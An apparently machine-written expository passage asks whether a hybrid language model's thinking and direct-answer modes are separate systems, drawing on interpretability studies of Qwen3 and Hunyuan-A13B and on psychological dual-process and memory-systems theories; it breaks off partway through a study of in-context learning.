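# Distinct systems or modes of one system: criteria for counting subsystems in neural networks

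## Fast answers, extended reasoning and the question of how many systems

A large language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Developers have trained some of these models, called hybrid models, to work in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out reasoning before it answers; in direct-answer mode, it should answer without doing so. Psychologists have long divided human thought into fast and slow kinds, and some people therefore describe a hybrid model as two systems. Others describe it as one system with two settings. The disagreement is partly about words, but much of it is about questions that experiments can test: which parts of the network do which work, and whether the model could still give one kind of answer if the parts that produce the other were damaged.

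Suppose a user asks a hybrid model for 47 × 86 in direct-answer mode, and the model replies 4,042. The user then asks again in thinking mode. This time the model writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, adds the two, perhaps rechecks the sum, and then gives 4,042. The visible steps differ, but it is harder to say what differs inside the network. Even asking that question properly requires some knowledge of how the network works.

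### Inside a transformer

Hybrid models are transformers, like nearly all current language models. Hunyuan-A13B, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent, is one example. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Hunyuan-A13B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report*. The network turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers in turn. Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

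A layer makes two such additions. The first comes from its attention heads, 32 per layer in Hunyuan-A13B. An attention head compares the current token with the tokens before it, gives each a weighting and brings over information accordingly; heads are the only parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which most papers call the MLP (for multilayer perceptron) and which works on each position by itself, through a large number of small units called neurons. If $x$ is the residual stream on entry, then, apart from some rescaling,

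$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x'),$$

and $x''$ goes on to the next layer.

Hunyuan-A13B is a mixture-of-experts model, which complicates the count of systems. Instead of one MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert runs on every token, and a router picks 8 of 64 specialised experts to run with it. The model uses about 13 billion of its 80 billion weights at a time.

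Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they stay fixed while it answers. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text, and they change with every token. Much of the confusion about "two systems" comes from failing to distinguish weights from activations.

At the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and uses the same number of layers, 32 here, however hard the problem is. Written reasoning gets around this limit by letting later passes use the results of earlier ones. For example, once "282" is in the text, attention heads can retrieve it in later passes.

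### Two modes, one set of weights

Tencent trained both modes together on examples that all contain a think block, enclosed by opening and closing markers, followed by the answer. The block holds step-by-step reasoning in the slow-thinking examples and is empty in the fast-thinking ones. The user picks a mode by including a control tag, a short string, in the prompt. Without a tag, the model defaults to thinking.

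The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on the model family that most of the interpretability work uses, describes the same layout. The flagship models learned to think in the first two stages of post-training (the training that follows the initial pass over a huge body of text) and to answer directly in the next two. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the switch works. When thinking is turned off, the chat software writes the empty block at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from there.

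Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, put this in one formula. The model writes its output one token at a time, so the probability of the whole, given a prompt $c$, is a product with one factor for each token:

$$P_W(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = P_W(y_1 \mid c)\; P_W(y_2 \mid c, y_1) \cdots P_W(y_n \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}),$$

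where $y_1$ is the first token the model writes, $y_2$ the second and so on, and $W$ stands for the weights. Both modes have the same $W$. Only the text to the right of the bars changes: in direct-answer mode $c$ includes an empty block, and in thinking mode the model's own reasoning piles up there before the answer begins.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so two prompts that begin with the same tokens have identical activations for those tokens. Qwen3's training examples place the tag after the user's question. When prompts follow this layout, the network processes "47 × 86" identically in both modes, and the activations first differ at the tag.

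*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes an even smaller trigger, a prompt that fills a reasoning model's think block with a ready-made statement that the thinking is over and then closes the block. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that direct responses, which skip the block, can still contain a worked solution. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition problem in direct-answer mode, compared with 11,394 in thinking mode. The length of those direct answers is a symptom of what researchers call reasoning leakage.

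Whether the two modes share all their weights is a design choice. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) proposes a hybrid model in which each layer has two MLPs, one for each mode, while the attention heads serve both, so part of the network differs between modes by design. Qwen3 and Hunyuan-A13B use the same weights for both modes, so any division within them would have to arise from training, and finding it requires tools for examining the network's internals.

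### How researchers look inside

The simplest method is to record activations during a run and search them for a pattern. Researchers usually train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations at one layer. Probes take little compute, but it is easy to read too much into their results. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran 750 problems through Qwen3-14B in direct-answer mode. The problems came from three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 distinguished the three kinds with 100 per cent accuracy. The team then removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close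 to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation was entirely a matter of format. This is slightly too strong, because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark also subtracted the kind of reasoning. The experiment does show that the probe could not distinguish the kind of reasoning from the benchmark's format. Probing a hybrid model raises the same problem, since its modes also come with different text.

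Ablation gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. The researcher removes or neutralises a component, often by setting its output to zero, and sees which abilities suffer. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed roughly five to ten attention heads at a time in two small reasoning models. They took the heads from circuits, which are sets of components and connections that preserve a given behaviour when researchers cut the rest. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions brought every mathematics and science score to zero. In the model with 7 billion, the corresponding cut raised the score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 40 to 50 per cent, a gain of about three problems out of 30. A collapse on every test is weak evidence of what a head is for, because general damage to the model would also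 lower every score.

In activation patching, the researcher saves activations from one run and writes them over the corresponding activations in another. If the second run then behaves like the first, the copied activations carried the information behind that behaviour. Hybrid models suit the method because the same question can go through the same weights in both modes. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) collected instructions that Qwen3 models followed in one mode and broke in the other, then patched activations from the successful run into the failing one, changing only the computation before the first generated token. At least one patch repaired the failure in 52 per cent of the 156 cases where thinking mode had broken a rule of exact form, such as a ban on commas, and in 31 per cent of the 59 cases where direct-answer mode had missed a requirement on the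 whole response, such as a word count.

Senthil Kumar considers the lower figure consistent with the idea that some of the benefit of thinking arises while the model writes its reasoning, and that such a patch can't capture this part. However, if the mode signal comes after the question, the question's tokens have the same activations in both runs, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Anything the patch transferred must then have been in the last few positions.

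A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations over two kinds of run. Whereas patching copies activations from one run into another, steering adds this vector to the residual stream as the model generates, to try to shift its behaviour from one kind toward the other. Random vectors of the same size make a good control. When Sahoo and colleagues tried to steer between their three kinds of reasoning, the targeted vectors scored 40.0 per cent on a measure of recovered accuracy and twenty random ones averaged 31.7 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.286). *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) treats the activation difference between the modes of a hybrid model as a "think direction" and measures how far additional training moves a model along it.

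Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to represent the activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and ideally a person can name what each one represents. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compared feature activity in thinking mode and direct answering. In thinking mode, a few features were strongly active, with a peak near 75 and a mean of about 9.0. Direct answering had a lower peak, near 60, but a higher mean, 11.7. One feature stayed between 72 and 76 in thinking mode across easy, medium and hard problems.

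### Where "System 1" and "System 2" come from

The language of two systems belongs to dual-process theories, psychological theories that divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) listed more than a dozen pairs of labels from this literature, such as heuristic and analytic or impulsive and reflective, under the headings System 1 and System 2. He warned readers not to infer from the table that there must be just two systems. Some of the theorists in it claim that there are two kinds of process without assuming anything about what underlies them.

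Machine-learning authors adopted the labels with less caution. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes ordinary language models such as GPT-4o as operating like System 1, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as emulating System 2. These labels apply to different models, but in a hybrid model both apply to the same weights, so the analogy can no longer settle how many systems there are.

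### Behaviour, activity and machinery

For the question to have an answer, a system (or subsystem) has to mean a part of a network that performs its own function and that researchers could damage, change or run largely independently of the rest. A mode is one of the ways the same machinery can operate. Switching a pocket calculator from degrees to radians changes the sine of 30 from 0.5 to about −0.99, but the same chip computes both, so this is a change of mode. The display is a subsystem because it can fail while the chip keeps calculating. "Pathway" is a useful neutral term for the components behind some behaviour when no one has yet shown whether they form a system.

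A model could also switch systems when it switches modes, even if all its weights are stored in one file. This would happen if a router like Hunyuan-A13B's learned to send reasoning to one group of experts and direct answers to another.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that interpretability researchers adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a device computes, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. In their example, a cash register computes sums. It may do this in decimal, carrying digits as it goes, and it may use mechanical parts or silicon. A finding about one of these levels does not settle the others. Arguments over hybrid models often conflate three questions that need to be separated in the same way.

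One question is whether behaviour differs between modes. It does, but this doesn't establish how many systems there are, just as the calculator's two sines don't. In Tencent's own tests, Hunyuan-A13B scored 87.3 on AIME 2024 in thinking mode and 30.6 in direct-answer mode. The two modes scored almost the same on IFEval, a test of instruction following (84.7 and 84.4), and direct answering scored higher on ComplexFuncBench, which tests the use of software tools (74.0 against 61.2). Thinking can also help on some questions and hurt on others within the same test. When Wang and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B from direct answering to thinking on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, 11.74 per cent of the questions went from wrong to right and 7.50 per cent from right to wrong.

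Activity almost certainly differs between modes, because different text produces different activations in any network. A difference in feature statistics therefore cannot by itself show how much comes from the mode and how much from the text. The location of the activity is more informative. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) logged which experts a Qwen3.5 model used while it wrote its reasoning and while it wrote its final answer. The model used much of the pool for reasoning and fewer experts for the answer, but the experts did not split cleanly into two sets. The study compared phases of one run rather than modes, and it did not switch off individual experts to test whether reasoning needed them.

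Whether the two modes count as separate systems depends on whether they use different machinery, and testing that requires intervening on the network. Park and colleagues looked for attention heads in Qwen3-8B that were specific to thinking mode and found none. The circuits for the two modes largely overlapped, and direct answering used additional heads. This is evidence against dedicated thinking heads in one model, but a specialised part could also be a group of experts or a subspace, meaning a set of directions in a layer's activations that may involve many neurons.

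There are three views on whether direct answering and extended reasoning are distinct systems. The first is that they are separate systems that happen to share a network. The second is that they are modes of one system, and that the differences between them come from the prompt and the text so far. The third is that there is no single right count, because the number of systems depends on whether the network is described in terms of neurons, heads, subspaces or weights.

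The views disagree on four points. The first is whether anyone can produce what psychologists call a double dissociation, in which ablating one part of the network impairs extended reasoning but spares direct answers, and ablating another part does the reverse. Such a result would support the two-systems view. The second is whether deliberate and automatic processing already coexist within one forward pass, before the model writes any reasoning. The third is what controls the difference between the modes. If it comes down to one variable, such as position along a think direction, it looks more like one system with an adjustable setting than two systems. The fourth is whether developers can train one mode without changing the other.

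## The case for two systems

A brain is one organ, yet many psychologists believe that it contains several memory systems. People who see two systems in a hybrid model can argue along the same lines. In its strongest form, their argument is that answering at once and reasoning at length place conflicting demands on a network, so training develops different machinery for each, though the two can share many parts. Psychologists have spent decades working out what evidence would support such a claim. Ashby and Ell point out in *Single Versus Multiple Systems of Learning and Memory* that researchers who study memory, category learning and reasoning all disagree about whether there is one system or several. Many of them propose a similar pair, with an explicit system that follows rules and an implicit one that works largely without awareness.

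### Jobs that one mechanism cannot do

Sherry and Schacter (1987), in *The Evolution of Multiple Memory Systems*, define a memory system as a set of mechanisms for acquiring, keeping and retrieving information that interact according to certain rules. They count systems as separate only when their rules are fundamentally different. They argue that evolution produces a second system when the features that make a mechanism good at one job make it bad at another, which they call functional incompatibility.

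Their main example comes from birds. A white-crowned sparrow learns the songs it will sing only between about 8 and 56 days after hatching. Some songbirds also ignore the songs of other species, and some keep a learned song for months without practising it. A black-capped chickadee may hide several hundred items of food in a day, each in a separate place. It has to remember every place for days, then stop going back once the food is gone. If it stored these places the way a sparrow stores songs, it would remember only the ones it used in early life and would keep returning to them when they were empty. If sparrows learned songs the way chickadees remember food, they would pick up other species' songs throughout their lives.

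Sherry and Schacter accept that an existing system can often take on new work. Human memory, for example, can handle telephone numbers and driving a car, although it evolved for neither. The argument for a second system therefore requires that the two jobs conflict, not just that they differ.

Separate locations are not enough to establish separate systems either. Suppose one brain region stores faces and another stores places, but both store and retrieve in the same way. Sherry and Schacter would not call these multiple memory systems. Similarly, two experts in a language model might hold facts about chemistry and French history. A researcher could damage one without damaging the other, but if both look up facts in the same way, their separation does not support the idea that answering and reasoning work differently.

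Sherry and Schacter distinguish a strong and a weak view of how much two systems may share. On the strong view, the systems share no components. On the weak view, they can share components as long as each combines them in its own way. Sherry and Schacter had no evidence to decide between these views and adopted the weak one because it requires fewer assumptions. The weak view also suits hybrid models better, because Park and colleagues found a large overlap between Qwen3-8B's circuits for the two modes.

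### One sentence, several memories

Schacter and Tulving (1994), in *What are the memory systems of 1994?*, set three criteria for a memory system, which require more than a conflict between jobs. First, a system should perform a distinct class of operations, meaning that it handles many tasks of one kind whatever their content. Second, it should have distinct properties, such as the information it deals with and the rules it follows. Third, converging dissociations should separate it from other systems. A dissociation is a case in which something affects one ability but not another, and dissociations converge when different tasks, patients and methods all show the same division. Schacter and Tulving distinguished five systems, which *Memory systems of 1999* lists as working memory, semantic memory (for facts), episodic memory (for events), procedural memory (for skills) and a perceptual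 representation system (for the form of words and objects).

An example from Tulving (1999), in *Study of memory*, shows how the criteria apply. A volunteer in an experiment sees the sentence "AARDVARKS EAT ANTS". Later she remembers seeing it, and she can also say what aardvarks eat. Tulving argues that no single stored record underlies both the memory and the knowledge.

One reason to posit two systems is functional incompatibility. Sherry and Schacter argue that a mechanism that extracts what stays constant over many occasions discards what makes each occasion unique. Their argument is about skills and single episodes, but it extends easily to facts. To know what aardvarks eat, the volunteer needs whatever this sentence has in common with other things she reads about aardvarks. She can forget the screen, the room and the day, but she needs those details to remember the experiment.

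The example also meets Schacter and Tulving's criteria. Storing when and where something happened is a class of operations that applies to a birthday party as well as to a sentence about aardvarks. The two kinds of memory also have different properties, because the volunteer could have learned the same fact from a book or a lecture but could remember this event only by experiencing it.

One dissociation comes from Tulving's study of KC, who suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1980. KC cannot recall a single event from his life, but he still plays chess, knows mathematics and history, and can slowly learn new facts. In healthy volunteers, Tulving and his colleagues found that recognising a word from a list did not predict whether a person could complete that word from a few of its letters. In a pilot study of blood flow in the brain, three people consistently showed relatively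 more activity towards the front when they reminisced and towards the back when they thought about facts.

Each of these results is weak support on its own. KC's case shows that knowledge of facts can survive without memory of events, but not that the reverse is possible. The word experiment separates episodic memory from perceptual memory, not from knowledge of facts, and the study of three people is very small. Tulving's argument rests on how well the results fit together, and a claim about language models should meet the same standard.

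### Types, systems and modes

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) apply similar reasoning to thinking and distinguish two types of processing. Type 1 is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes minimal demands on working memory. A practised reader recognises a familiar word in this way. Type 2 relies heavily on working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible. To work out what would happen if a bridge closed, a person has to imagine the bridge closed without coming to believe that it is. Stanovich calls this separation of imagination from belief cognitive decoupling. In their theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may replace.

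Evans and Stanovich treat only these features as defining. Psychologists often add that Type 1 processing is fast, unconscious and biased, and that Type 2 is slow, conscious and correct. Evans and Stanovich treat these traits as correlates, which often accompany the defining features but don't have to. Intuition can be right, for example, and careful reasoning can go wrong. A hybrid model's modes differ most visibly in speed and length, and on this theory neither difference would show that the model was using two types of processing.

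Evans and Stanovich also gave up the labels "System 1" and "System 2", which Stanovich had used in 1999. "System 1" sounds like a single system, but autonomous processing has many sources, including conditioning, emotional regulation and well-practised skills. Stanovich now writes of "the autonomous set of systems". He and Evans still hold that a true difference of type implies distinct cognitive and neurological systems, but their theory gives no reason to expect exactly two.

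They use "mode" differently, to mean a style of Type 2 thinking, such as careful or casual, that can vary by degrees. A hybrid model's two settings might also be modes in this sense. When Qwen3-8B writes thousands of tokens of reasoning in direct-answer mode, the contrast with thinking mode looks more like casual versus careful reasoning than Type 1 versus Type 2. A fair test for two types would compare extended reasoning with answers that include no reasoning.

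### Five criticisms and the replies

Critics of dual-process theories complain that the definitions are numerous and vague. Evans and Stanovich largely agree, so they rely on autonomy and working memory instead of the longer list of features.

Critics also object that the listed features often fail to occur together. The psychologists Kruglanski and Gigerenzer calculated that six two-way distinctions allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations, of which a dual-process theory would permit only two. Evans and Stanovich reply that they know of no theory this strict, and that a single feature is enough to separate the types if it is both necessary and sufficient. The logic is sound, but the distinction then depends entirely on the chosen feature, and the one they choose, demand on working memory, comes in degrees.

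Another criticism is that thinking varies along a continuum and has no distinct types. Evans and Stanovich answer that people differ by degrees in their ability and willingness to do Type 2 thinking. These differences change the probability that Type 2 thinking overrides a default answer, and that probability can vary smoothly even when the two processes are distinct.

Another objection is that a single process could explain all the data. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich point out that anything a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so this doesn't show whether the mechanisms differ. The same reply applies to language models. Both modes of a hybrid model generate text by the same next-token formula, but this doesn't show that they are one system, because two quite different mechanisms inside the network would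 also share that formula.

The remaining criticism is that the evidence is weak, and here Evans and Stanovich rely heavily on experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
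|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Both logic and belief clearly affected the answers. Evans and Stanovich concede that a conflict like this shows two influences but does not by itself show two processes. They give more weight to what happens when people have to hurry or do a second task that occupies working memory. Logical accuracy then falls and belief bias rises, as one would expect if the burden impaired Type 2 processing and people gave the default answer. If the burden only made the problem harder, people should guess more instead. Brain imaging also links logical answers that override belief to parts of the right prefrontal cortex, and people of higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better when the instructions tell them to reason logically. A critic can still hold that people under pressure switch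 to an easier rule within one system, but Evans and Stanovich find this implausible because the evidence from three different methods agrees.

### Predictions for a language model

Each of these criteria suggests a claim that researchers could test on a hybrid model.

| Criterion | Claim about the model |
|---|---|
| Functional incompatibility (Sherry and Schacter) | Parts that suit one job do the other badly, so forcing both jobs through the same parts lowers performance. |
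| Different rules of operation (Sherry and Schacter) | The parts behind direct answers carry out a different kind of computation from the parts behind extended reasoning. |
| Distinct class of operations (Schacter and Tulving) | Ablating the reasoning parts impairs multi-step work on any subject, from algebra to scheduling. |
| Distinct properties (Schacter and Tulving) | The two sets of parts differ in several ways, such as the information they use and the stage of training at which they form. |
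| Converging dissociations (Schacter and Tulving) | Ablation, patching and further training all divide the network in the same place. |
| Autonomy (Evans and Stanovich) | The question triggers a default answer inside the network even when the model has instructions to reason first. |
| Dependence on working memory (Evans and Stanovich) | Interfering with the model's working memory shifts its errors towards the default answer and leaves direct answers intact. |
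| Hypothetical thinking (Evans and Stanovich) | Ablating certain parts makes the model treat suppositions as facts, while simple recall survives. |

Functional incompatibility is harder to test than it looks, because a single mechanism can produce both kinds of output if it responds to the control tag. A real incompatibility would concern the weights: values that are good for one mode would have to be bad for the other. Let $L_D(W)$ be the average error of a network with weights $W$ in direct-answer mode, and $L_T(W)$ its average error in thinking mode. The cost of sharing is then

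$$\Delta = \min_W \big[L_D(W) + L_T(W)\big] - \min_W L_D(W) - \min_W L_T(W).$$

The first term is the lowest total error that one network can reach when it has to handle both modes. The other two are the lowest errors that networks of the same size can reach when each handles only one mode. $\Delta$ can't be negative, because two separate networks can always do at least as well as one shared network.

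A large $\Delta$ would show that the jobs compete, but perhaps only for space, since two specialists together have twice as many weights as one network. A small $\Delta$ could mean that one flexible mechanism handles both jobs well, or that the network had room for two mechanisms and developed both. Conflict between the jobs is therefore a reason to look for separate mechanisms, but only examining the network's internals can show whether they exist.

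### Written reasoning as working memory

If Type 2 processing depends on working memory, a language model needs an equivalent to do it, and the obvious candidate is the text it writes while reasoning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes working memory as a system that temporarily holds and manipulates the information needed for reasoning and goal-directed behaviour.

Written reasoning clearly maintains information, such as the "282" in the working for 47 × 86, but the addition happens in the forward passes that read the text. The network also has to do the decoupling. If a model writes "suppose the bridge is closed", something in the network has to stop this from affecting later statements about the real bridge. Human working memory holds far less than thousands of tokens of reasoning, but Evans and Stanovich class limited capacity as a correlate rather than a defining feature,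 so this difference does not rule out comparing written reasoning to working memory.

Attention heads read the activations at earlier positions, not the words, and those activations may contain more than a human reader would see in the text. But if a researcher erased the activations and kept the text, the network could compute them again, so the text is enough to preserve everything the model carries forward from one pass to the next.

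Whether this puts a second system partly outside the weights depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a system has to lie within the network, the written text can't be part of it. The model is then like a person who does long division on paper. The paper lets them solve harder problems but doesn't add a system to their brain. A defender of two systems could draw on Sherry and Schacter's weak view, which allows systems to share components. Extended reasoning would then be a cycle of writing and rereading that shares the weights with direct answering. If a researcher broke this cycle by blocking the written steps, the model could still answer directly.

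This is a good argument for a model whose weights show no internal division, but it has two weaknesses. Any direct answer longer than one token uses the same cycle, so the two modes differ only in how much they use it. Extended reasoning also seems to depend on direct answering. The step "47 × 6 is 282" is a direct answer, and a model that could not produce such answers would probably not get far with a longer calculation. This dependence makes it harder to find damage that stops direct answers but spares extended reasoning, which is half of a double dissociation. Dependence alone is not evidence against separate systems, however, since Tulving endorses the view that no subsystem of the brain works normally without support from others.

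### Assuming the division in advance

Some studies of language models build the two-part division into their method and then report it as a finding. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, prompted 15 models to answer questions by fast thinking, with no written reasoning, and by slow thinking, with it. Before measuring anything, they defined fast thinking as the retrieval of stored knowledge and slow thinking as the same retrieval followed by a "reasoning adjustment". With $A_{\text{fast}}$ and $A_{\text{slow}}$ as the model's accuracy under each prompt, they set

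$$C_{\text{knowledge}} = A_{\text{fast}}, \qquad C_{\text{reasoning}} = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}}.$$

For example, on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 67.8 per cent with fast thinking and 71.8 per cent with slow thinking. The method therefore counts 67.8 points as knowledge and the 4.0-point gain as reasoning.

No result could have counted against this division, because it follows from the definitions. The method counts an answer calculated within the model's forward passes as knowledge, and another useful fact recalled while writing out its reasoning as reasoning. A model that immediately answers 47 × 86 with 4,042 has probably done some calculation, since few texts would contain that product, but the method would count this as pure retrieval. The measure of a capability can even be negative. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion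 weights, scores −3.9 for reasoning because slow thinking corrected 13.8 per cent of its answers and spoiled 17.7 per cent. That figure makes sense as a net change in score but not as an amount of reasoning ability.

The work is still useful as a study of behaviour. Averaged over the 15 models, slow thinking raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3.0 in political science. The smallest LLaMA model, with 1 billion weights, abandoned 52.6 per cent of its correct fast answers when it reasoned, whereas the one with 70 billion abandoned only 7.2 per cent. Their rates of correcting wrong answers were much closer, at 29.4 and 38.1 per cent. In this family, the larger model was better mainly at keeping correct answers. But a single system could produce all of these results if slow thinking simply gave it more text to work from.

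Yang and colleagues also claim that knowledge lies mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. But if "knowledge" means whatever the model gets right by fast thinking, a layer that matters for fast answers will look like a knowledge layer even if it performs calculations.

A better experiment would measure retrieval separately, by asking the model for each fact that a question requires and then testing whether it can combine those facts without writing anything down. The belief-bias experiments are more convincing for a similar reason. Type 2 processing is defined by its use of working memory. When a second task occupied that memory, people gave more of the answers that their beliefs favoured, although the definition was also consistent with random guessing.

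## The case for one system with several modes

Evans and Stanovich take the rise in belief bias under time pressure as evidence of two types of processing. Mugg (2015), in *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, holds that a single reasoning system could explain the same evidence. He compares it to a mixing board, with a switch or slide for each contrast that psychologists draw: conscious or unconscious, automatic or controlled, inductive or deductive. Every control has a definite position on any one attempt at a task, but people can move the controls as they work, perhaps without noticing.

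Dual-process theorists have traditionally expected these controls to move together, but Mugg does not. In his view, a hybrid model's control tag would be one of several controls, along with the rest of the prompt and the text the model has written so far. Part of the case for this view is that the evidence for two systems in people is weaker than it looks. The rest comes from small neural networks that behave in both of the ways that supposedly require two systems.

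### Features that fail to line up

*The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen, 2016) explains why it matters whether the features on the traditional list go together. If "unconscious", "associative" and "evolutionarily old" tend to occur together, a psychologist who learns that a process is unconscious can predict that it is probably associative too. Philosophers call categories that support such predictions natural kinds, and the chemical elements are a standard example. If the features vary independently, the predictions fail and the two types are little more than labels.

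The philosopher Richard Samuels calls this mixing the "crossover problem", and Sorensen discusses six possible cases. One, from Samuels, concerns Arabic numerals. People judge the size of a familiar numeral in about 200 milliseconds and seem unable to stop themselves, so the process is fast and automatic. But numerals are a recent invention, so the process can't be evolutionarily old. Sorensen also cites several studies suggesting that implicit racial attitudes are unconscious but follow rules.

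A theorist can accommodate one or two such cases by dropping evolutionary age from the list. Sorensen would accept that the features go together if they did so more than 80 per cent of the time, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. His six cases can't show whether the actual rate is above that threshold, since that would take a representative sample of mental processes. But they do show that the presence of one feature isn't enough to infer the others without checking.

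Sorensen also points out that some features go together almost by definition, since an automatic process is bound to be fairly fast. Similarly, a language model's direct answers take less time than extended reasoning because they contain fewer tokens, so their speed is not evidence about the underlying mechanism. Pairings are more informative when the features could occur separately, and in hybrid models some do. In reasoning leakage, for example, a model set to one mode behaves in a way typical of the other.

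### Matters of degree and shared rules

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, the critics who counted 64 possible combinations of features, propose the Unimodel. As Sorensen describes it, this theory places the features of thinking on a continuum and allows for intermediate and hybrid cases, so it does not require two types. They also argue that the same rules can underlie intuitive and deliberate judgement. For example, a learner driver may have to remind herself to check the mirror before signalling, and a year later she follows the same rule without thinking.

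Neither argument rules out two systems. Two systems can produce gradual differences together, just as a hot tap and a cold tap can produce every temperature in between. Evans and Stanovich use the same reasoning in their reply about the probability of overriding a default answer. The driver's case is also ambiguous, because her driving would look the same whether or not practice had moved the rule from one mechanism in her brain to another. Gradual differences in speed or effort are therefore poor evidence for either one system or two.

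### What the narrower theory can still explain

Evans and Stanovich avoid the crossover problem by defining their two types through autonomy and working memory alone. Mugg replies that a theory this narrow either loses the explanatory power expected of dual-process theory or has to rely on the old list of features. Suppose a psychologist knows only that someone used working memory to reach an answer. She can't infer from the definition whether the reasoning was slow, conscious or correct. With only the definition, the theory explains little. To predict that the reasoning was slow and conscious, she would have to rely on the correlations that crossover puts in doubt.

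The first half of the dilemma is too strong. The narrow theory explains less than the old theory was supposed to, but it can explain why a second task increased belief bias, a result that did not follow from its definitions.

Mugg also attacks the usual argument for two systems, an inference to the best explanation. People's judgements show two patterns, two systems would account for them, and no other account is as good, so there are probably two systems. Mugg tries to break the third step. He works through five much-studied effects, among them belief bias and the conjunction fallacy (the tendency to rate "a bank clerk and a feminist" as more probable than "a bank clerk"), and argues that a single system can explain them equally well. Probability theory shows what follows if he is right. With $D$ for the data,

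$$\frac{P(\text{two} \mid D)}{P(\text{one} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{two})}{P(\text{one})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{two})}{P(D \mid \text{one})}.$$

The left side is the odds of two systems against one after seeing the data, and the first ratio on the right is the odds beforehand. If both theories predict the data equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Mugg's argument would then remove a reason to believe in two systems without providing a reason to believe in one.

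Sorensen also appeals to simplicity, arguing that if two theories explain the same facts, scientists should prefer the one with fewer types of process. This makes a single system more probable before the evidence is considered, but a defender of two systems can cite Sherry and Schacter's functional incompatibility as a prior reason to expect two.

A one-system theory is useful only if some possible result would count against it. Mugg says such a theory could not accommodate two reasoning processes that run at the same time and leave a person with contradictory beliefs. The psychologist Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that people do have such beliefs, but Mugg replies that the evidence does not show this. The dispute is hard to settle from behaviour because an experimenter would have to distinguish believing an answer from feeling drawn to it. For example, someone may know that a woman can't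 be more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk, and still feel drawn to the first option.

### One network, two learning profiles

Researchers can train a single network and see how it behaves, but they can't build a person with a single system to do the same. Language models can learn in two ways. In-weight learning is ordinary training, in which software measures the network's errors and adjusts its weights. In-context learning happens while the weights stay fixed. Given the prompt "Oslo: Norway; Lima: Peru; Cairo:", a trained model picks up the pattern and continues with "Egypt".

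Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare these with the two learning systems that psychologists have proposed for people, one that quickly infers rules and one that adapts gradually. Each supposed system is associated with a different effect of example order. People learn better from blocks of related examples when a simple rule governs the task, but from randomly ordered (interleaved) examples when there is no simple rule. Russin and colleagues wanted to know whether one transformer could show both effects.

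Their first task used 64 items, each with one of eight lengths and one of eight orientations, divided into categories A and B. In the rule-like version only one feature mattered, so short lines might be A and long lines B. In the rotated version the boundary ran diagonally, so both features mattered. The network trained on 32 items. In the human experiment that inspired the task, blocking improved performance by 0.47 standard deviations on the rule-like version, and interleaving improved it by 0.33 on the rotated version.

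A transformer trained from scratch, with no ability to learn in context, learned better from interleaved examples in both versions. After blocked training, it classified exactly half of the studied items correctly because learning the second category had overwritten the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. To produce in-context learning, Russin and colleagues first trained networks on 12,000 similar tasks until the networks could learn a new task from the examples in a prompt, a procedure called metalearning.

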